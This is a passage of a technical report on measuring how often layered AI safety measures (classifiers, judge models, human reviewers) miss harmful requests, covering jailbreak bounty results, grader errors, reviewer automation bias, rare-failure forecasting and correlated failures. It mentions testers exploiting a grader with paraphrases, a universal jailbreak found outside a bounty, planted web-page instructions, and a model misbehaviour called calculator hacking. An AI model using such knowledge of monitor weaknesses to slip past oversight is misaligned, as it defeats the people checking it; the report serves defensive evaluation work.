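Small counts also limit comparisons between versions. Testers found 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 attempts on an earlier system, or 19 per million. The rate for the production system was 5 per million, with an exact interval of about 0.1 to 28 per million. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the production system would occur about 15% of the time. The measured rate also depends on the testers' skill. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but Cunningham and colleagues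 disclose that experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### When the grader makes mistakes

In a test with thousands of attacks, another model, called the grader, usually labels the results. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real misses that it marks as misses, and its specificity is the share of stopped attacks that it marks as stopped.

Even a good grader can badly distort a small miss rate. Suppose a layer faces 10,000 attacks and misses 100 of them, a true rate of 1%. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity correctly marks 90 of the 100 real misses, but also marks 3% of the 9,900 stopped attacks as misses, which adds 297. The reported miss rate is 387 in 10,000, or 3.87%, almost four times the true rate.

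Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a form that suits a failure rate:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the sensitivity and f is the share of stopped attacks that the grader wrongly marks as misses, which is one minus the specificity. In the example:

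(0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 0.01

The correction recovers the true 1% only because the example assumes exact values for s and f. In practice, a tester estimates them from cases that people have also labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a model that judged whether two peer-review comments made the same point. The model was right on 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs. Its three errors on non-matching pairs are consistent with a true error rate from 0.7% to 9.0%. With that much uncertainty about f, the corrected miss rate in the example could be from zero to about 3.5%.

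When the miss rate is low, most of the human labelling should therefore go to stopped attacks, because errors in f distort the estimate most. About 3,200 labelled examples would reduce the standard error from this source to a third of a percentage point. Having people check all 387 cases that the grader marked as misses would take less work. That would remove the 297 false misses, and the only remaining errors would be the ten real misses that the grader overlooked.

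A grader with low sensitivity causes the opposite error. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model found roughly one in five of the known failure patterns in agents that handle transactions. When such a judge finds no failures, no formula can recover the true rate, so people have to label some cases independently. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, because its denominator is then close to zero.

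The correction assumes that the grader is as accurate on the test cases as on the cases people labelled. Attackers can make this assumption false. In the bounty programme, the grader awarded points for technical details that matched a list, and the most successful testers exploited this with harmless-looking paraphrases and very long answers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that many high-scoring answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied, so the count of successful attacks was probably too high.

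Human reviewers can also disagree about labels. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by coding agents as risky or not, and their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ji and colleagues reduced this problem by fixing in advance what each user had authorised. A person then agreed with their grader on 44 of 50 actions (88%), but this figure is overall agreement, and the correction requires separate figures for sensitivity and specificity.

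### Counting what goes to a human

Some layers have a third outcome besides stopping a demand and missing it, which is to pass it to a person. A tester should report these cases separately, because their effect depends on the reviewer:

combined miss rate = (missed by the layer + escalated × reviewer's miss rate) / demands

The judge in Yang's study allowed 8 of 560 dangerous actions and escalated 47. If a reviewer approved 86.4% of the escalated actions, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers approved dangerous commands, the combined miss rate would be (8 + 47 × 0.864) / 560, or 8.7%. That is close to the 9.8% that would apply if there were no reviewer and all 47 went ahead. The 8.7% is only an illustration, because the testers saw different commands in a different product.

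The setting can change how a tester counts an escalation. When auto mode runs unattended, repeated blocks end the process because there is nobody to ask, so the tester can count the action as stopped.

Measuring a safety layer's miss rate requires dangerous or faulty cases that the experimenter has planted or can identify. A reviewer's approval rate is a different measure. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are harmless. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which used faulty cases, 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

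Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 hidden faults with usable results, a miss rate of 61%. The exact confidence interval is 48% to 72%, though it treats two tasks by the same person as independent. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. A deployer therefore cannot use reviewers' confidence to tell which approvals are sound. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

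These were faults in short programs, not dangerous commands, and the participants had more time than someone clicking through permission prompts. Even so, the results fit two known tendencies that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes. Automation bias leads people to accept a system's suggestions even when those suggestions are wrong. Anchoring makes them more likely to agree with a decision they see before forming their own.

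A reviewer's miss rate also depends on how many actions the other layers escalate. Suppose one filter escalates 60% of dangerous actions to a fresh reviewer who catches 17% of them, the rate for Anthropic's testers early in a session. The reviewer stops about 10% of all dangerous actions. Now suppose a different filter escalates every dangerous action, but also so many harmless ones that the reviewer's catch rate falls to 5%, the testers' rate late in a session. The reviewer then stops only 5% of all dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* also argues that beyond some point, sending more actions to a person makes the system less safe.

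Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions were not a random sample and users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in the work users did in each mode.

A deployer can measure its own reviewers' miss rate by occasionally replacing the text of a prompt with a dangerous command that never runs, as Anthropic did. This resembles a proof test on an idle valve, except that the test can change the reviewer. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The groups had only 12 and 6 people. If the effect is real, reviewers who have just learned that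 they missed a planted command will be unusually alert for a short time, so a second test soon afterwards will overstate their usual reliability.

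## How can failures too rare to appear in tests be estimated?

A layer that passes every test may still have a miss rate above zero. Passing only sets an upper limit on that rate, which depends on the number of tests. To justify a lower figure, an assessor needs other evidence: how close the system came to failing, what people had reason to believe about it before testing, or what happened once it was in use.

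### The rule of three

Suppose a layer stops all n demands in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the demands are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

If a layer passes n independent tests without a miss, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The exact limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and it is close to 3/n because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 tests without a miss, the layer could still miss 1% of demands. Claiming a miss rate of at most one in a million takes about three million tests without a miss. With one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes about 4.7 million tests.

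Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more tests than setting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes ten million runs.

The rule also assumes that every test is relevant. If a set like Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios, each run ten times, produced no misses, the limit would be 0.4% if the runs were independent but 4% if all ten runs of a scenario always had the same result. A grader that recognises only half of the misses also doubles the limit.

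Human testers cannot easily run millions of tests. At the pace of those who attacked Anthropic's classifiers in 2026, three million attempts would take about 26,000 hours.

### Why testing alone cannot support extreme claims

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this figure is not absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

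Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that average to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

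Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Assuming this trend would continue, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because faults that cause frequent failures appear early and get fixed, and the remaining ones seldom cause failures. In tests of one military command system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

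Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a day in use, the expected test time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. Many AI safety layers fit this description. A classifier on an internal tool may receive 200 harmful requests a year, yet a computer could run three million tests on it in three and a half days. Finding three million realistic, distinct harmful requests and labelling the results correctly is harder than running the tests.

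Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a period without failures says about the future. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, the chance that it runs for a further time t after a time t₀ without failure is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure has only an even chance of running for that long again without one. Similarly, a layer that has passed 10,000 tests without a miss has about a 1% chance of stopping the next million demands without one. The same tests can justify much more confidence only if the observer already had strong reasons to trust the system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

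### Extrapolating from near failures

A test that produces no failures may still show how close the model came to one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse the same request 9,999 times and answer it once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the chance that each query in a small test set gets a harmful answer, which it calls the query's elicitation probability. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest in a much larger set of queries.

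The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. Let p be an elicitation probability and 1/n the share of queries whose probability is at least that high. Jones and colleagues convert p to a score and assume that the highest scores lie on a straight line:

score = −ln(−ln p)

ln(1/n) = a × score + b

The method estimates a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then uses them to predict the score for a larger n. As a simplified example with only two points, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast elicitation probability of the worst query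 is about 0.2% in 10,000 queries and 1.7% in 100,000.

To check such forecasts, the researchers used a model to generate 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of queries and compared them with results from larger samples. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers.

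| Forecast | Queries tested | Queries forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst query, all settings | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time; average error about fiftyfold |
| Worst query, hundredfold extrapolation | 900 | 90,000 | Within a factor of ten 86% of the time |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | Average error about twentyfold |

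The forecasts had a 72% success rate but an average error of fiftyfold, so some were wrong by several orders of magnitude. Forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information, the average error was only about 1.5-fold.

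The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it does not cover users who change their attacks after seeing the model's answers. It also assumes that the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues expect it to extend to billions of queries, but a billion is about 10,000 times the 90,000 queries in their main test.

Later work has made it possible to measure elicitation probabilities with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

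To avoid sampling on that scale, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reduced the weight of each answer to correct for the change. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives one once in ten. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001 of a failure. About 50 would appear in 500 samples, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its accuracy depends on how well the judge labels the answers.

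Small changes in wording had a large effect. Phi-4, another open model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of their paraphrased requests to closely forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. Because they split the requests at random, paraphrases of the same request fell into both groups, which made this easier than forecasting for entirely new requests.

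Kim and colleagues found a similar concentration of failures in school mathematics problems. For one problem template, 82% of a model's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. They sampled failure-prone inputs more often and corrected for the oversampling afterwards, which reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, without access to the model's weights. For example, they find the most extreme tenth of answers, generate more prompts like the ones that produced them, and find the most extreme tenth again. If a fifth of the answers in the third round cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they studied extremely long and repetitive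 answers and drew their prompts from an artificial distribution. They therefore warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

All of these methods require a measure of how close each case came to failure. A classifier's score could provide one, but a fixed rule either covers a command or does not, so it gives these methods nothing to extrapolate from.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

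Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability assigned to each possible miss rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors could defend a complete prior, so in conservative Bayesian inference they state only the part they can defend. Of all the complete priors consistent with that part, the calculation uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives such worst cases for the probability that software will keep running without failure.

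Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a layer misses at most one demand in 10,000, and assumes nothing else about its miss rate. The layer then stops all 1,000 demands in a test. How confident can the assessor now be that it misses at most one in 1,000?

The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000, the highest rate that the stated belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above one in 1,000. A much higher rate would probably have produced a miss in the test, so the clean result would have counted strongly against it. The chances of passing all 1,000 tests at these two rates are:

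- at one in 10,000: (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.905
- at one in 1,000: (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.368

confidence = (0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.957

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the assessor can be at least 95.7% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 demands. Under the rule of three, 95% confidence in the same claim would take about 3,000 tests, so the prior belief replaces about 2,000 of them. With the same prior, the chance of stopping all of the next 1,000 demands is at least 88%, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who has no prior knowledge.

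These gains depend heavily on the prior. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence instead of 90% ends at 71%. An assessor who is 90% confident only in the claim itself, that the layer misses no more than one in 1,000, stays at 90% after any number of clean tests. This is because, in the worst case, the true rate is either exactly one in 1,000 or barely above it, and no test can distinguish the two.

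*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lists possible sources of support for a prior: formal analysis of the code, the record of similar systems and improvements in development methods. It also warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.

Independence is easier to defend for some AI systems than for others. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual justification that demands are rare and the system's memory is effectively reset between them. Separate chatbot conversations may come close to this, but successive steps in a long agent session do not, and neither do a user's repeated rewordings of a refused request.

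### Incidents in service

Incidents reveal failures under real conditions, including kinds that no tester thought of. But the deployer can rarely calculate a miss rate from them, because it usually doesn't know how many harmful requests the system faced. Ten incidents in a year imply a joint miss rate of one in 1,000 if there were 10,000 harmful requests, and one in 100,000 if there were a million. Incidents may also increase only because use has increased.

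Under-reporting adds a second unknown:

reported incidents = demands × joint miss rate × share of misses reported

Suppose a service receives a million harmful requests a year and nobody reports a miss. If people reported every miss, the rule of three would give an upper limit of three in a million. If they report only one miss in 20, the limit is 60 in a million. Reporting is likely to be lowest for deliberate misuse, since users who wanted a harmful answer have little reason to report it. A deployer can estimate the share of misses that get reported by reviewing a random sample of traffic and checking how many of the misses found there were already in the incident log.

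Regular sampling of traffic also provides a denominator for calculating failure rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four of OpenAI's model releases. They used a grading model to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and reported rates per 100,000 conversations. Multiplying such a rate by the number of conversations in a year gives an expected yearly count, without any estimate of how many requests were harmful. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, where rates may differ.

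Near misses occur more often than incidents and so provide more data. In a stack, a near miss is a demand that only the last layer stopped. Suppose an output classifier stops 400 harmful answers in a year that every earlier layer missed. If it misses 10% of the harmful answers that reach it, about 444 reached it and 44 got through, but if it misses half, 400 got through. The classifier's ordinary miss rate may be too low for this calculation, because these answers have already got past the other layers. The logs must also record which layer stopped each demand. A small deployer may see too few near misses to use this method unless it pools data with others.

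### When a change voids earlier evidence

Test results and service records describe one version of a system in one environment. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the same software can be much less reliable at one site than at another. They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the system.

A model update changes the model's own refusals, and it can also change the miss rate of an unaltered output classifier, which now has to judge text written in a different way. A new tool creates new kinds of demand on the safety measures. For example, an agent that gains web access will encounter instructions planted in web pages, which earlier tests did not include.

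New users change the mix of requests. Suppose a layer misses 0.1% of harmful requests in English and 5% of those in other languages. If 1% of harmful requests are in other languages, the overall miss rate is 0.15%. If the service expands abroad and that share rises to 20%, the overall rate rises about sevenfold, to 1.1%. A deployer that has measured each group separately can recalculate the total from the new mix, as long as the rate within each group stays the same.

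Williams and colleagues tested a way to forecast how often an updated model would misbehave in use. They took conversations with the previous model, removed its last answer and had the new model write another. The rate of misbehaviour in the new answers served as the forecast. Over three releases, most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was right about the direction of the change 84% of the time.

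A simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model, did about as well overall for GPT-5.4. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so its advantage was in detecting changes. Its worst forecast was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including differences in the tools. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

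The simulation also cannot support a claim that a failure rate is as low as one in a million, because the researchers set the lowest rate at which they expected to notice a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or one conversation in 33,000. Rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. Evidence can therefore go out of date even when the model stays the same.

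A deployer can use the record of earlier updates to set the prior for conservative Bayesian inference. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development process has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successful updates would give 9/10, which is the 90% confidence in the worked example. The deployer could then claim a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 after 1,000 clean tests of the new version.

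This assumes that the new update resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products. It also assumes that each of the eight versions missed no more than one demand in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that at 95% confidence would have taken about 30,000 tests without a failure for each version.

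## Why do separately built safety layers fail on the same cases?

Two teams that never communicate can still build safety layers that miss the same cases, because some cases are harder to catch than others. This violates the product rule's assumption that one layer's misses are independent of another's. Shared parts, such as a common base model, increase the overlap.

### From a correlation to a joint miss rate

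Suppose two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same demands, and the correlation between their misses is phi (φ). Then:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If each layer scores 1 on a demand it misses and 0 on a demand it stops, the covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the layers' individual miss rates. The correlation between the scores, phi, is that covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). The joint miss rate is therefore exactly p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)), whatever causes the correlation.

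For two layers that each miss 10% of demands, with a phi of 0.4:

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.4 × √(0.09 × 0.09) = 0.01 + 0.036 = 0.046

The true rate is 4.6 times the 0.01 given by the product rule. The second layer still cuts misses from 100 to 46 per 1,000 demands. It stops 90% of demands in general, but only 54% of those that get past the first layer.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are better, given the same positive correlation (phi) between their misses. If two layers each miss 1% of demands and phi is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.0041, about 41 times the product of 0.0001. A phi of just 0.01 makes the joint miss rate about double the product. A test too small to distinguish a phi of 0.01 from zero therefore cannot justify multiplying miss rates this low.

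Phi can reach 1 only when both layers have the same miss rate. Yang gives its upper limit as √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller rate. For miss rates of 5% and 10%, the limit is 0.69. Phi reaches the limit when the weaker layer also misses everything the better layer misses. A phi of 0.6 between those two layers would mean their misses overlap almost as much as possible.

### Demands that are hard for every layer

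The beta-factor model attributes joint failures to a shared cause, such as sand in a pipe. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs written by independent teams can still fail together more often than the product of their individual failure rates. The paper studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the majority output is used, but its argument applies equally to safety layers.

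Call θ(x) the difficulty of demand x. It is the chance that a layer misses x, if the layer is picked at random from all those that teams might have built. Two independently built layers both miss x with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of this over all demands:

joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The second step uses the standard formula for variance. The average of θ is the ordinary miss rate. The product rule predicts the square of that average, and the variance is the excess over that prediction. The variance is never negative and is zero only if every demand is equally hard.

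Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful requests are plainly worded and the other 100 are disguised:

| Requests | Number | Difficulty | Missed by one layer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 4% | 36 | 1.4 |
| Disguised | 100 | 64% | 64 | 41.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% on average | 100 | 42.4 |

Multiplying the two layers' miss rates predicts 10 joint misses, but there are about 42, a correlation (phi) of 0.36. The layers' misses are independent within each category of request. They are correlated overall because 64 of the first layer's 100 misses are disguised requests, so the second layer receives a much harder mix than the first did and misses 42% of it.

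*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with a larger gap. On average, one program fails on 0.58% of demands and a pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times what the product rule predicts. The failures are concentrated in 1% of the demands, and the rest are harmless to every program.

Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs matter when the target failure rate is very low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. A single program fails on one input in 5,000 on average. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with these differences in difficulty it takes 17 programs.

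The model describes what to expect on average. Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that a specific pair of programs needs separate treatment because its failures may overlap more or less than the average pair's. An assessor usually cannot measure difficulty directly either, because that would take many independently built layers. The model explains why failures are likely to be correlated, but a deployer has to count joint misses to find out how strongly.

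### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in much the same way, so the same demands are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If teams use two different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty for each demand:

joint miss rate = average of (θ_A × θ_B) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

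A covariance can be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. It is negative when demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the stack then fails less often than the product rule predicts.

Suppose disguised requests are hard for an input classifier, while answers written in code words are hard for an output classifier. Out of 1,000 demands, 100 are of the first type, 100 are of the second and 800 are neither. Each classifier misses 64% of the type that is hard for it and 4% of everything else, for an overall miss rate of 10%. Both classifiers miss only 6.4 of the same demands, compared with 42.4 for the two layers that shared a weakness, and phi is −0.04. If ten demands were of both types, phi would be zero and the product rule would be exactly right.

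Some engineers try to make separately built versions differ by requiring teams to use different programming languages or tests. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus did this for the flight control software of the A320. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps them catch errors in the requirements. A company that keeps the builders of its AI filters apart may likewise catch fewer of these errors.

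Another option is to vary the input and keep the layer the same. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment that reran faulty programs on slightly altered versions of the inputs that had made them fail. The chance of another failure ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault. By analogy, having a judge model recheck a command in paraphrased form might correct one kind of miss but rarely another.

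### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against another program that had already gone through several million tests.

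The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 0.97% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their measured rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The overlap varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3. Their phi is 0.59, the highest possible at those failure rates, and stacking the two would be no better than using the Virginia program alone. Another Irvine program failed 260 times but never on the same input as any of the nine Virginia programs.

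About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, so rounding errors gave wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one student considered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier researchers had used and helped to correct.

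*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many joint failures of the separately written programs came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. A search for components shared between AI safety layers could therefore miss some sources of correlated failure.

Redundancy still improved reliability. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while voting groups of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one per million.

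The reply answers criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment tested a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own later experiment, there was only one identical pair among the 82 faults found before acceptance.

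Knight and Leveson responded that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also said that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. They cited a NASA study of 20 programs as confirmation, later published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). John Kelly, one of their critics, co-wrote it.

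The critics may be right that a stricter process would lower the correlation, but according to the reply nobody had tested this in a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson limited their claim to the problem they studied. The programs were a few hundred lines long, and most of the students who wrote them had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that failures are independent, but its tenfold excess of joint failures does not provide an estimate for AI systems.

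N-version programming was expensive for decades because each version cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with the method again.

### What AI layers have in common

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that two programs fail independently on any given demand. AI safety layers may not meet even this condition, because their builders often start from the same materials.

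The most obvious shared part is the base model. If a deployer fine-tunes one open model into both a chatbot and the filter that checks its answers, a harmful request in a language the base model barely learned may get past both. Layers with separate base models can still share training data. For example, two vendors that train their filters on the same public collection of jailbreaks may both miss a technique that the collection lacks.

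A written policy has the same role for safety layers as the specification had for the 27 programs. If the list of topics behind Anthropic's classifiers omits a dangerous topic, neither the input nor the output classifier will have examples of it to learn from, however different the two models are.

When several filters are trained on examples labeled by the same model, they can all learn that model's mistakes and miss the same cases. If that model also grades the tests, it may mark these misses as successes, and the measured joint miss rate will be too low.

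Wrong labels can also make independent layers appear correlated. Suppose two layers independently miss 1% of harmful requests each, but 1% of the test cases labelled harmful are harmless and both layers correctly let them through. Each layer appears to miss about 2% of the cases, and both appear to miss the same 1%, which gives a phi of about 0.5. A tester should have people check the labels on the cases that every layer missed before attributing the misses to a shared cause.

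More testing may not remove the shared weaknesses. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, and they suggest that testers tend to overlook the same things as programmers. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. The same could happen to AI filters if their developers train them all against the same red-team attacks. The joint miss rate might still fall, but by less than the improvement in each filter suggests.

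These causes are hard to tell apart after the layers have failed. Yang notes that independently built layers can miss the same cases just because those cases are difficult, so joint misses do not prove that the layers share a part.

### Correlated errors across language models

Buying each layer from a different vendor, a common way to seek independence, may not be enough to achieve it. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that different language models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests are systematically correlated, and used the pattern to sort the models into groups.

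*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using results for 349 models from one source and 71 from another. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models, one of which adds vision to a text-only model, agreed 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. These two models have no publicly stated connection.

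The study also found that errors were more correlated between models that shared characteristics and between more accurate models. Replacing a filter's model with a better one could therefore lower its miss rate but make its misses more correlated with those of the other layers. By the formula above, the joint miss rate would fall by less than expected, and could even rise.

Unlike phi, this kind of agreement covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they are wrong together. Two models might rarely fail on the same question but always choose the same wrong option when they do. The reliability of a safety stack depends on whether both layers miss the same demand, which they can do for different reasons.

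*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

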